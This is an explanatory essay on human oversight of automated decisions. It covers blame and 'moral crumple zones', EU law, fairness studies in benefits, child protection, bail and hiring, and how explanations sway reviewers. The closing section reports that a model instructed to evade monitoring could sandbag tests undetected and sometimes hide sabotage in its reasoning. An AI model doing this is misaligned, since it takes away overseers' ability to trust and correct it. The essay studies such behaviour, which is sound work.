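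Tracking depends heavily on which reasons count as relevant. If the managers set the threshold low to save money, and the program saves money, it tracks their reasons very well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can answer that saving money isn't a relevant moral reason for withholding what someone is entitled to. But the theory doesn't specify which reasons should count, so an office has to settle that by moral argument before it can test whether the system tracks them.

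Tracing fails in a different way when the caseworker only confirms. She may accept responsibility for the hold because her name is on it, but she doesn't know what produced the score. The developers know that but may not know how little time she has. The managers know about the quota but may know nothing about the model. Each has only part of the knowledge that the condition requires one person to have. When the caseworker judges first and sees the grounds for the score, she understands enough to explain her decision to the claimant and knows that doing so is her job.

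Some people can still be responsible when a decision can't be traced to anyone who can answer for it. Managers who put a system into use without making sure that someone could answer for it have neglected their own duty, which is a reason to hold them responsible.

### The person nearest the machine

Even when several people share responsibility, investigators may stop at the first one they reach. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, described this danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

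On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone in the car. Her job was to watch the road and take over if necessary.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to bicycle to unknown object, and discarded her earlier movements each time, so it never correctly predicted her path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross the road away from a crossing. The software recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had built in a one-second delay before any emergency response, to avoid needless braking after false alarms, so the warning sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber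 had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving.

Vasquez could have braked or steered at any time, and would probably have avoided the collision if she had been watching the road. Investigators found that she had spent much of the journey looking down at her phone. But she had no say in how the software treated pedestrians or in the one-second delay. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The Board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks inadequately, supervising its operators badly and doing too little about their complacency.

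Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. A county prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable as a company. In 2020 a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash.

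Vasquez is an imperfect example of a moral crumple zone because she had real control over the car and neglected to use it, so some of the blame was fair. But Uber had given one person the job of watching a mostly reliable system for hours, which vigilance research had long shown people do badly. Tracing responsibility properly would have also included the people who designed her job.

The caseworker who confirms has a stronger excuse than Vasquez, who could have seen Herzberg by looking through the windscreen. The letter from the shelter was nowhere on the caseworker's screen. If a newspaper reported the claimant's story, the office could discipline the caseworker, announce that it had dealt with the problem and leave the score and the quota unchanged.

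The people a decision affects can also end up in a moral crumple zone. Kandikatla and Radeljić cite Ranisch and colleagues' warning that when doctors involve patients in AI-assisted diagnosis, both can become scapegoats for the system's errors. In the benefits office, someone might tell the claimant she should have explained her changes of address.

### Feeling responsible

An overseer may blame herself even if it is unfair to blame her. Faas, Uth and colleagues (*Don't blame me*, 2026) tested how people's sense of responsibility changes when software narrows their choices. They analysed the answers of 274 people who had each supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten short flights. Thirty seconds into each flight, something went wrong, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and an alarm sounded. Ten seconds later the video stopped, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose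 one of six actions or reject them all.

A simulated AI system disabled actions that it classed as unsafe. It left participants with six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on their group. In the first nine drone flights, the right action was always available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, because Faas and colleagues wanted every participant to experience at least one crash. Participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale.

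People with one option felt less responsible than those in every other group. They were also less inclined to think they had caused the crash or could have foreseen and understood it. People with two, four and six options did not differ significantly. The software could therefore remove four of the six actions without significantly weakening people's sense of responsibility, but removing five clearly weakened it.

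Performance followed the same pattern. People with one option made better and faster decisions, while those with two did no better than those with six. The software therefore made the drone safer in this experiment only when it left the overseer no real choice.

The people with one option could still reject it, just as the caseworker who confirms can refuse a hold. But they rejected it in only about 3 per cent of their decisions, and the rejection rate across all groups was below 2 per cent. Faas and colleagues suggest that rejection was a "pseudo-choice", because doing nothing couldn't save the drone. The caseworker, by contrast, can save the claimant by refusing a wrong hold, but she has no way of knowing when to refuse.

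People with one option felt less responsible, but they didn't clearly hold anyone else more responsible. Ratings of the developer's responsibility were similar in every group. The paper's summary reports no change in ratings of the AI system's responsibility, but its detailed results show a significant difference between the groups with one and six options. Across the experiment, participants held the AI and its developer about equally responsible. Faas and colleagues find this worrying because overseers who treat software as a moral agent may wrongly assume that its recommendations reflect moral considerations.

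The experiment measured how responsible people felt, not how responsible they were or how much others would blame them. The drones weren't real, and the participants weren't trained overseers. Participants with six options may also have felt more responsible partly because they had already made mistakes. They had probably each crashed a few drones through bad choices before the last flight, while participants with one option had hardly any chance to do so.

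In the final flight, however, people who had a choice of actions felt more responsible for the crash than those who had none, even though nobody could have prevented it. If real overseers react the same way, a company could get them to accept blame by giving them several buttons, even if none of the buttons worked. Faas and colleagues see this risk and argue that oversight based on pseudo-choices shouldn't satisfy the law.

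### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". The right covers decisions that have legal effects on a person or affect her in a similarly significant way, such as by withholding a benefit. It does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly agreed or if a law authorises the decision and protects her interests. In the first two cases, she must at least be able to give her side, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

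The word "solely" in Article 22 creates a loophole, because an organisation could put a person at the end of an automated process and claim that the article no longer applied. European data protection authorities have tried to prevent this with guidance that requires more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The caseworker who confirms would probably fail this standard because she never sees the file. But a claimant who receives a letter with a caseworker's name on it can't easily tell how the office reached its decision.

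The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole further in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored how likely a woman was to repay a loan, and a lender had refused to give her one. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a score and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise both companies could have denied making an automated decision, the lender because it had decided for itself and SCHUFA because it had made no decision.

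That is very close to the software company's answer to the claimant. If an outside company calculates her score and the office nearly always follows it, the company may count in law as the decision-maker, even though a caseworker gives the final approval. The judgment doesn't define "strongly". A high rate of acceptance doesn't show whether a caseworker reads the files, so a court would have to ask how she reaches her decisions as well as how often she agrees with the score.

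Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, guard against automation bias, disregard or override the output, and stop the system. The Act also requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Its high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to decide whether to grant or withdraw benefits.

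These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start for systems on the list in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them until 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028.

Article 14 would improve the caseworker's screen, and the accompanying duty would strengthen her authority. But neither sets a minimum time for each file or requires her to form a view before she sees the score. Faas and colleagues think a choice between approving and ignoring a recommendation might comply with the Act in some settings. An office could therefore formally comply and still overload its caseworkers, and naming the overseer more clearly makes her easier to blame.

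### Justifying the algorithm first

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks that laws requiring people to oversee government algorithms start from a mistaken premise. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from several countries. Some restricted decisions made without human involvement, some required officials to keep the discretion to override an algorithm, and others required human oversight to be meaningful.

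Green found that the policies rely on human oversight even though research suggests that people are "unable to perform the desired oversight functions" (quoted in Kandikatla and Radeljić). He also found that the policies therefore "legitimize government uses of faulty and controversial algorithms" without fixing the algorithms' flaws. Once an official is there to catch mistakes, an agency can adopt a program that it could never have defended without human oversight. If the official misses a mistake, she gets the blame, while the agency's leaders and the company that sold the program are better protected than before.

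This turns the moral crumple zone into policy. It also weakens the simplest version of the accountability claim, that putting a human in the loop ensures that someone answers for the decision, because the person who answers for it may be the one who could do least about it.

Green proposes moving the main safeguard from the individual overseer to the institution. An agency that wants to use an algorithm would first have to justify using one at all for that kind of decision, and show evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public, or bodies accountable to it, would review the justification before the agency could go ahead.

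Institutional review can also become a formality, especially if the agency writes its own justification and nobody outside has the expertise to challenge it. And a review carried out months earlier cannot decide whether a particular claimant should get her money. She still needs someone to read her file and explain the decision to her. Green's proposal is better understood as a condition for giving a caseworker that task than as a replacement for the caseworker.

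To meet this condition, the benefits office's managers would have to explain why a change of address should count against anyone, and test whether caseworkers who handle 200 claims a day notice wrong recommendations. They could run the test by planting errors from closed cases before the program went into use. If the caseworkers caught only one error in five, the managers would know in advance that the other four would get through, and could hardly blame the caseworkers for missing them.

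## Whether human judgement makes decisions fairer

By planting old errors, the benefits office could learn how many wrong holds its caseworkers miss, but it would also need to count the results for different groups of claimants to learn whose payments those holds stop. Supporters of human involvement expect it to prevent unfairness to groups as well as to individuals, but a caseworker who is good at correcting mistakes about individuals can still make inequality between groups worse.

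### The individual and the group

Binns (2022) argues in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice. He uses this term for the idea that an official should assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them.

The fraud-risk score can't meet this standard because it generalises from earlier cases. In a related argument about courts, Geddes (2022) writes in *The Death of the Legal Subject* that predictive algorithms draw their authority from patterns in a population, whereas the law has traditionally relied on a careful evaluation of the person concerned.

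A literal ban on generalising would rule out human judgement too. The caseworker believes the letter from the shelter partly because she has seen genuine ones before. Unlike the score, she can respond to a fact that its designers did not foresee. A program that read whole files might also pick up the letter, which would narrow the difference, but someone would still have to decide whether an unforeseen fact justified an exception.

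Nobody can tell from a single file whether an office treats groups equally, because that depends on many decisions taken together. Under one standard, honest claimants in every group must be equally likely to have their claims wrongly held. Another compares how often members of each group get a job, a loan or a payment.

A caseworker can judge a case on its merits only if she is free to depart from the rule, and she may use that freedom unevenly. She might find some people easier to believe. Even if she has no prejudice, some people's circumstances are easier to document or closer to her own experience. Each well-founded exception is fair to the person who receives it, but everyone else stays under the rule.

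### Two groups and a cruder score

Suppose the office replaces its program with a cruder one. The office has 1,000 honest claimants in group A, who were born in the country, and 1,000 in group B, who arrived recently and often have documents in another language. The new program wrongly flags 100 people in group A and 200 in group B. Caseworkers review every flagged claim. They clear 60 per cent of the honest people flagged in group A but only 30 per cent of those in group B, because they have no time to get documents translated.

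| | Group A | Group B | Difference in rates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score wrongly flags | 100 | 200 | 10 percentage points | 2 |
| Caseworkers clear | 60 | 60 | | |
| Office wrongly withholds payment | 40 | 140 | 10 percentage points | 3.5 |

Human review helps both groups, and 120 people keep payments that the score alone would have stopped. Since the caseworkers clear the same number in each group, the gap between the groups stays at 10 percentage points. But honest people in group B, who were twice as likely as those in group A to lose their payments under the score alone, are three and a half times as likely with caseworkers involved.

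If the score flags a share *f* of honest people and caseworkers clear a share *c* of those flagged, the office wrongly withholds payment from a share *f*(1 − *c*) of honest people. The ratio between the groups is therefore 2 × (0.7 ÷ 0.4), or 3.5. Caseworkers reduce the ratio below the 2 produced by the score alone only if they clear a larger share of the honest people flagged in the group that the score flags more often.

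The caseworkers still help group B by reducing an honest member's risk from 20 to 14 per cent. A ratio can also exaggerate the harm. If one person in group A and five in group B lost their payments, the ratio would be 5, but few people would be harmed. The gap better indicates how many extra people an inequality harms, while the ratio shows how unevenly the risk falls, so an office should look at both.

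If the caseworkers had instead cleared 40 per cent of each group, they would still have helped 120 people, but the gap would have been 6 points and the ratio 2. They could even have made the groups equal by clearing 10 people in group A and 110 in group B, leaving 90 uncleared in each. But that would have meant withholding money from 50 people in group A whom they would otherwise have cleared, which would violate individual justice.

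Correcting the score avoids that conflict because nobody in group A would be worse off. If the team found out why the score flagged group B so often and reduced the number of people flagged in that group to 100, the same caseworkers would leave 40 people in group A and 70 in group B without their money.

### Screening calls about children

Some of the best evidence that people can correct a machine comes from the Allegheny County child-protection hotline. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used a technical fault there to study this. The hotline's risk score, which the county introduced in August 2016, runs from 1 to 20 and reflects the chance that the county will later place a child outside the home or receive another call about them. For some of the highest-risk cases, the screen also shows a "mandatory" label, and a worker then needs a supervisor's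 approval not to investigate.

Because of the fault, workers sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the correct scores and checked whether workers had followed the wrong ones. The data covered 11,802 referrals from before and after the score's introduction. Running this as an experiment would have been unethical because it would have meant deliberately giving workers false information about children at risk.

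Workers investigated 66 per cent of the children whose cases carried the mandatory label, but only 57 per cent of those labelled by mistake. They were even better at spotting scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of the cases that should have scored higher and around 30 per cent of the others. The county opened a case for services in more than half of the underestimated cases they investigated, compared with 15 per cent of the others in that range.

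These workers were well placed to judge. They heard the call themselves, could still find the correct information in the county's records, and had learned to screen calls before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether workers hired later would do as well.

The workers were much worse at noticing scores that were too high. Outside the top range, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no comparable correction of overestimates. Such scores may put a family through an unnecessary investigation, while scores that are too low may leave a child in danger. De-Arteaga and colleagues also summarise an older study of sentencing in Maryland that found a different pattern, in which judges tended to discount mistakenly harsh recommendations but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences.

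One explanation is that people look hardest for the mistakes they most fear making. If so, the claimant who fled needs a caseworker who worries about withholding money from honest people. An office that disciplines staff for paying fraudsters, but never for wrongly withholding money, would encourage them to worry about fraud instead.

De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that workers followed the mandatory label more readily for Black children than for white children. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) examines what would have happened if the tool had decided alone. It repeats an earlier published analysis using corrected data from the county, covering 35,697 children. The table gives the share of children investigated. The last row and the ratios are calculated from the paper's figures.

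| | Black children | White children | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 | 1.18 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 | 1.16 |
| Tool alone, investigating all high-risk cases | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 | 1.36 |
| Tool alone, investigating only "mandatory" cases | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 | 1.56 |

The workers' decisions were far less unequal than the tool's would have been. However, the gap was already 7.8 points before the county had a tool, so the workers mostly prevented automation from widening it. The size of the improvement also depends on a hypothetical policy, because the tool only produces scores and someone would have had to choose the score that triggered an investigation. A stricter threshold would have given a smaller gap and a larger ratio, but the workers do better on both measures either way.

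Equal investigation rates may not be the right goal here. If hardship puts more children in one group at risk, investigating both groups equally often could leave some of those children unprotected. Stapleton and colleagues also warn against judging the workers by the outcomes the tool predicts, because the workers weren't trying to predict those outcomes.

AI can also make people's decisions fairer. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that giving workers access to a risk score reduced unwarranted racial differences in investigations of low-risk children. A low score may have prompted workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children and rely less on a stereotype. Together with the Allegheny results, this is quite good evidence for collaboration in child protection, where workers can correct some of the tool's mistakes and use its scores to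 avoid some of their own.

### Following the advice for some people

A reviewer can also make a neutral recommendation unfair by following it more readily for some people than for others. Ben Green, the critic of oversight policies, and the computer scientist Yiling Chen found signs of this in experiments published in 2019. They asked people recruited online to predict how risky it would be to release defendants before trial. Participants who saw a risk score still predicted less accurately than the score alone. The score also led them towards higher estimates of risk for Black defendants and lower ones for white defendants. But the participants were members of the public reading short profiles, and professionals who make such decisions every day might behave differently.

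Evidence about real judges comes from Kentucky, which had long given them an assessment of the risk that a defendant would commit another offence or fail to appear in court. According to *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), the version in use from March 2011 added points for factors such as a pending case or an earlier conviction. It added two points if a defendant had no verified local address or had lived in the area for less than 12 months, so the woman who moved from shelter to shelter might have had a higher score there as well. Judges learned only whether the risk was low, moderate or high.

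In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) studied 142,089 cases and used the high-risk ones as a comparison group. If judges became more lenient only where the recommendation applied, the law was probably the reason.

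Judges did become more lenient, but more so towards white defendants. Compared with the high-risk group, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants whom judges released without money bail rose by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, judges had treated Black and white defendants with these scores similarly, so inequality grew even though both groups gained, as in the invented benefits office.

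If judges had always followed the recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points more likely than white defendants to face money bail, because they more often had high scores. The actual gap was 9.3 points. Judges' discretion therefore made outcomes in Kentucky more unequal, whereas workers' discretion in Allegheny County made them less unequal. Kentucky's scores could still have been unfair, because they counted earlier convictions and missed court dates, which may reflect unequal treatment.

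Most of the racial difference arose because judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, whatever the defendant's race. When Albright accounted for differences in how judges responded to the law, the racial difference shrank by 75 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. A judge might therefore treat Black and white defendants alike and still contribute to a racial gap across the state.

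Albright suggests that recommendations protect judges from blame, and may protect them less in racially mixed places. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, people can see the mistake, but they can't see whether a person kept in jail would have stayed out of trouble. The link between the racial mix of a judge's defendants and her response to recommendations becomes uncertain, however, once Albright accounts for whether the county is rural.

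In a revised version of the paper, Albright (2025) no longer reports the racial comparison among the results. She also points out that the law required judges to consider the risk level, which they seem to have ignored in about a fifth of cases before. The unequal response may therefore have been to the whole law and not only to the recommendation.

### When the recommendation is biased

The benefits office might hope that its caseworkers would resist a program that discriminated. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested a similar hope in an experiment run by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. They asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some participants used a system that discriminated, and others used one programmed to be fair.

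The professionals followed the advice in 55 per cent of cases, whether or not it was biased. They overrode the fair system as often as the discriminatory one, so their overrides did nothing in particular to stop discrimination.

According to the EU Policy Lab (2025), an AI system designed to be fair reduced gender bias in people's choices but did not eliminate it. The participants' own biases still affected the results, so human review removed some of the fairness the designers had built in.

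A 2025 experiment at the University of Washington, described in HRD's trade-press article *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, suggests why careful people might miss bias. In each of four trials, participants chose three of five candidates to interview. Four were equally well qualified, and their names and affiliations, such as treasurer of an Asian student union, signalled their race. Participants had no AI advice in the first trial. In the other three, they saw neutral, moderately biased or severely biased recommendations, which the researchers simulated to control the amount of bias.

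*BiasLab* (2026), a study of bias in language models, cites a finding that people chose candidates from different racial groups at equal rates when they had no advice, but chose a racially biased system's favoured candidates up to 90 per cent of the time when it advised them.

Since four of the candidates were equally qualified, a participant could have read every application closely and interviewed the three that the system favoured without misjudging any of them. The unfairness appears only when someone compares many choices, so reviewers can't detect it just by paying attention to each case, which is what they are supposed to be good at. The experiment may overstate how much people defer in real hiring, where candidates usually differ in ways that give a recruiter a reason to disagree.

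More encouraging results come from Denmark. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies that recruiters at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal, handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, a program recommended 100 candidates. The recruiter could look through the list and then search the database herself, or ignore the list and only search. Kaya and Bogers divided the rate at which women were selected by the rate for men, so a score of 1 means parity and a lower score means women were under-represented.

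| How candidates were chosen | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| The program's top recommendations, with no recruiter | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who ignored the list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who used the list and then searched | 0.854 |

Recruiters who used the program's list may have made the results fairer both by choosing among its recommendations and by searching for candidates themselves afterwards. The candidates they picked from the list scored 0.791 for fairness, better than the program alone, and those they found in their own searches scored 0.876. More deliberation also went with fairer results. The score was 0.734 for candidates these recruiters only saw, 0.783 for those whose details they opened and 0.854 for those they contacted.

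These figures seem to count against the order test, because recruiters who saw the program's suggestions first produced the fairest lists. But the recruiters in Kaya and Bogers's study chose which method to use, often based on the vacancy's difficulty and industry. Since the researchers compared the chosen candidates with everyone in the database, a different mix of vacancies could change the score even if nobody chose more fairly. The difference between 0.813 and 0.854 is also small, and Kaya works for Jobindex.

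The mix of vacancies can't fully explain why men were over-represented. When Kaya and Bogers looked at 87 job categories separately, they found men over-represented in 74 of them, even childcare, where 63.7 per cent of the CVs belonged to women. Recruiters did considerably better than the program, but they did not reach parity.

The Danish recruiters also had a larger role than the participants in the other two experiments. They could find candidates the program had missed, whereas participants in Washington had to choose from the five they were shown. This may be part of why the recruiters did better, although the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. It fits the idea that a collaborator needs a real part in the work, beyond a veto over someone else's shortlist.

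### More than the power to override

These studies suggest that a person can correct a system if she has independent information and is looking for the kind of mistake it makes, but none of them supports the claim that adding a person makes decisions fair. To find out whether she corrects mistakes equally well for everyone, an office needs records of her decisions, a way to compare them across groups and some contact with the people affected.

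The caseworker should record a short reason whenever she accepts or overrides a recommendation to withhold payment. A reason such as "Letter from shelter explains the moves" shows the correction team what the score is missing. "Letter not in English, no time to translate" shows her manager that the problem is the quota or the lack of a translator. But recorded reasons can be sincere and sensible while the pattern of decisions is still unfair, since the participants in Washington could have given a good reason for every candidate they chose.

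The office therefore also has to compare results by group, but clearance rates alone are misleading. If caseworkers clear fewer flagged claims in group B, they may be treating its honest members worse, or more of its flagged claims may be fraudulent. Managers could get a clearer answer by planting copies of an honest closed file that differ only in details suggesting group A or group B. They could also thoroughly investigate a random sample of held claims, including those from people who never complained.

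An audit has to cover the decisions as well as the score. *BiasLab* notes that New York City forbids employers to use automated hiring tools without an independent, published bias audit. If the benefits office audited only its cruder score, it would find a ratio of 2 and miss the ratio of 3.5 that claimants experience. It should also compare caseworkers and branches with one another, because an inequality like Kentucky's would be hard to see in any one person's decisions.

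These comparisons require knowing which group each person belongs to. In 2021 Jobindex stopped asking job seekers for their gender and age, so that recruiters couldn't take them into account. Kaya and Bogers then had to work out many people's gender from their first names to measure fairness. The benefits office could avoid this problem by keeping this information in a separate file that auditors can see and caseworkers can't.

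Managers also need to choose a standard of fairness, and the software provider's may not be the right one. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that a person overseeing a hiring system under the EU's AI Act would not have to accept the provider's statistical measure and should apply EU non-discrimination law, which has relied less on statistics and more on context. This makes it harder to tell whether the system has unduly influenced her, because there may be no agreed correct decision to compare with hers.

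A caseworker shouldn't use audit results to balance the numbers herself, for instance by holding an honest person's payment because group A has done well that week. The results should go to people who can change the score, the quota or the translation budget.

The claimant also needs a way to be heard, since she may be the only person who knows why she moved. An appeal after the hold is better than nothing, but people who know the language and the system will probably find it easier to use. If 20 people in each group of the invented example appealed successfully, the office would still be wrongly withholding money from 20 people in group A and 120 in group B. The gap would still be 10 percentage points, and the ratio would have risen to 6.

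The office could instead call everyone the score flags before it stops their payments, and ask them, in a language they understand, about the facts that raised the score. The caseworker would need time to consider the answers. The call would give many people in group B their first chance to explain a letter that nobody at the office had been able to read.

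## What people must be able to see

Before a caseworker can call a claimant about the facts that raised her score, she has to know what those facts were. The claimant may want to know whether anyone read her file. A journalist may want to know whether caseworkers ever change what the program recommends. Supporters of human involvement call all of this transparency, but it involves three separate demands:

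1. The collaborator can see why the system produced its output.
2. The decision subject can learn what the person and the machine each contributed to the decision.
3. The public can learn whether the person's role has any effect.

An office can meet one of these demands and fail the others. A claimant can't see a list of grounds that appears only on the caseworker's screen. Even with a full account of her own case, she can't tell whether caseworkers catch most wrong holds or hardly any.

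### Explanations that persuade

The obvious way to help the caseworker is to have the program explain its recommendations. A useful explanation makes her more likely to accept a recommendation that is right and less likely to accept one that is wrong. An explanation that makes her more likely to accept both persuades her without helping her tell them apart.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that earlier studies of explanations had mostly used an AI system much more accurate than the participants. In such a study, an explanation can improve people's accuracy just by persuading them to agree with the AI, and the AI alone would be more accurate still. They therefore chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions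 from a law school admission test. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation and how confident it was. Others also saw an explanation, such as highlights on the words that had influenced the AI most.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw its recommendation and confidence reached 89 per cent, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, they raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could see the AI's mistakes and learned to rely on it less.

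The same thing could happen in the benefits office. A caseworker who sees "three changes of address in twelve months" beside a high score may become more confident that the hold is right, because frequent moves sound suspicious. That line helps the claimant only if the caseworker can also open the file and find the letter from the shelter.

### Making people think first

People may also not think about explanations at all. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suspected that people form a general impression of how competent a system is and then stop examining its reasons. They asked 199 participants to pick out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals and choose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. In two designs, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. In three others, participants had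 to either click to see the suggestion, make their own choice before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

| How participants worked | Right ingredient, all meals | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| Click, decide first or wait | 57% | 27% |

The designs that slowed people down reduced the share who followed a wrong suggestion from 64 to 48 per cent. But they didn't improve overall accuracy, and when the AI was wrong, participants still did much worse than people who had no AI. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a 30-second wait. The case for having the caseworker judge first therefore still depends partly on her forming her own view, which a delay alone does not guarantee.

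Participants who trusted or liked the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. An office that asks its caseworkers which screen they prefer may therefore choose the one that leads to more wrongful holds.

### Explanations from language models

A language model can write a fluent explanation for any answer, including a wrong one. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed 125 high school graduates a model's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that were too hard for most of them to solve. Each participant saw answers to eight problems and had to say which were right. Half the answers were wrong.

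| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The answer and the model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| The answer and a summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| The answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. This fits the results for one-sided arguments but overstates the problem with written reasoning, which raised acceptance of right answers and left acceptance of wrong ones almost unchanged. Participants who saw the full reasoning judged 60.4 per cent of answers correctly overall, the same as those who saw both sides. The apparent advantage of seeing both sides is also uncertain, because each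 group judged only about 100 wrong answers. The drop from 54.2 to 46.9 per cent amounts to about seven judgements, and Palod and colleagues report no significance tests for these figures.

Other evidence gives some support for showing both sides. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people who saw a model's arguments for both possible answers were more accurate when its own guess was wrong, although this came from an exploratory analysis. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that ordinary explanations improved people's use of advice by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points, but made no significant difference to how often they correctly overrode bad advice (40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them).

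*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result for explanations. On logic questions from the law school admission test, when the model was wrong, people found the right answer 27.5 per cent of the time if they saw only the model's answer and 47.5 per cent if they also saw its explanation. With explanations, their overall accuracy was 72.5 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for the model alone. But on visual puzzles that involved finding the missing piece of a pattern, explanations made people more confident without making them more accurate.

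One plausible reason is that an argument about a short text is easier to check than a description of a visual pattern, because a reader can compare the argument with the text line by line. That can't be the full reason, because Bansal and colleagues found no gain from explanations on the same kind of logic question. Their explanations were written by people and were at most two sentences long. When Cohen and colleagues reused them, they helped less than the model's own explanations. Each group had only 20 people, so the result needs repeating before an office relies on it.

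Missing information is especially hard to notice. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a picture, a situation and a model's moral verdict on it. The verdict came with reasoning, in which the researchers had often planted a flaw. People noticed 69 per cent of contradictions and 66 per cent of invented details, but only 39 per cent of omissions. Even when the reasoning was sound, about 16 per cent reported an error, so some of those counted as noticing an omission were probably guessing. Confident wording made people less likely to spot errors but didn't change how much they said they trusted the system.

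An explanation of the claimant's score has this kind of omission if it lists her three moves but leaves out the letter. Its statements are all true and consistent with each other, so the caseworker can notice the gap only if she has read the file.

### Whether a model's written reasoning is reliable

An explanation can also mislead people about how the system works. If a fraud-risk score adds up points, the office can list exactly how many points each fact contributed. But a language model writes an explanation the same way it writes any other text, so the explanation may not match the calculation behind the answer. Many models now write out steps before they answer. These steps, known as a chain of thought or reasoning trace, look more like a record of the model's work.

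The reasoning steps a model writes out do have some influence on its answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted hints into the reasoning of three models, and elements that had appeared in over 99 per cent of their answers became 73 to 92 percentage points less common. According to the title, the models don't report this influence, so a caseworker who asked a model why its answer had changed might get a false account.

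A right answer can also come with bad reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) tested models specially trained on school mathematics. On the hardest problems, which went beyond those in their training, 31.6 per cent of the models' correct answers came with invalid steps. The paper cautions that a model may still have done useful work internally, and that the experiments didn't measure whether the written steps reflected that work.

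Developers have become more guarded about written reasoning. In 2025, according to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called it a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged, when GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026, that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in tests without being detected and could sometimes hide sabotage.

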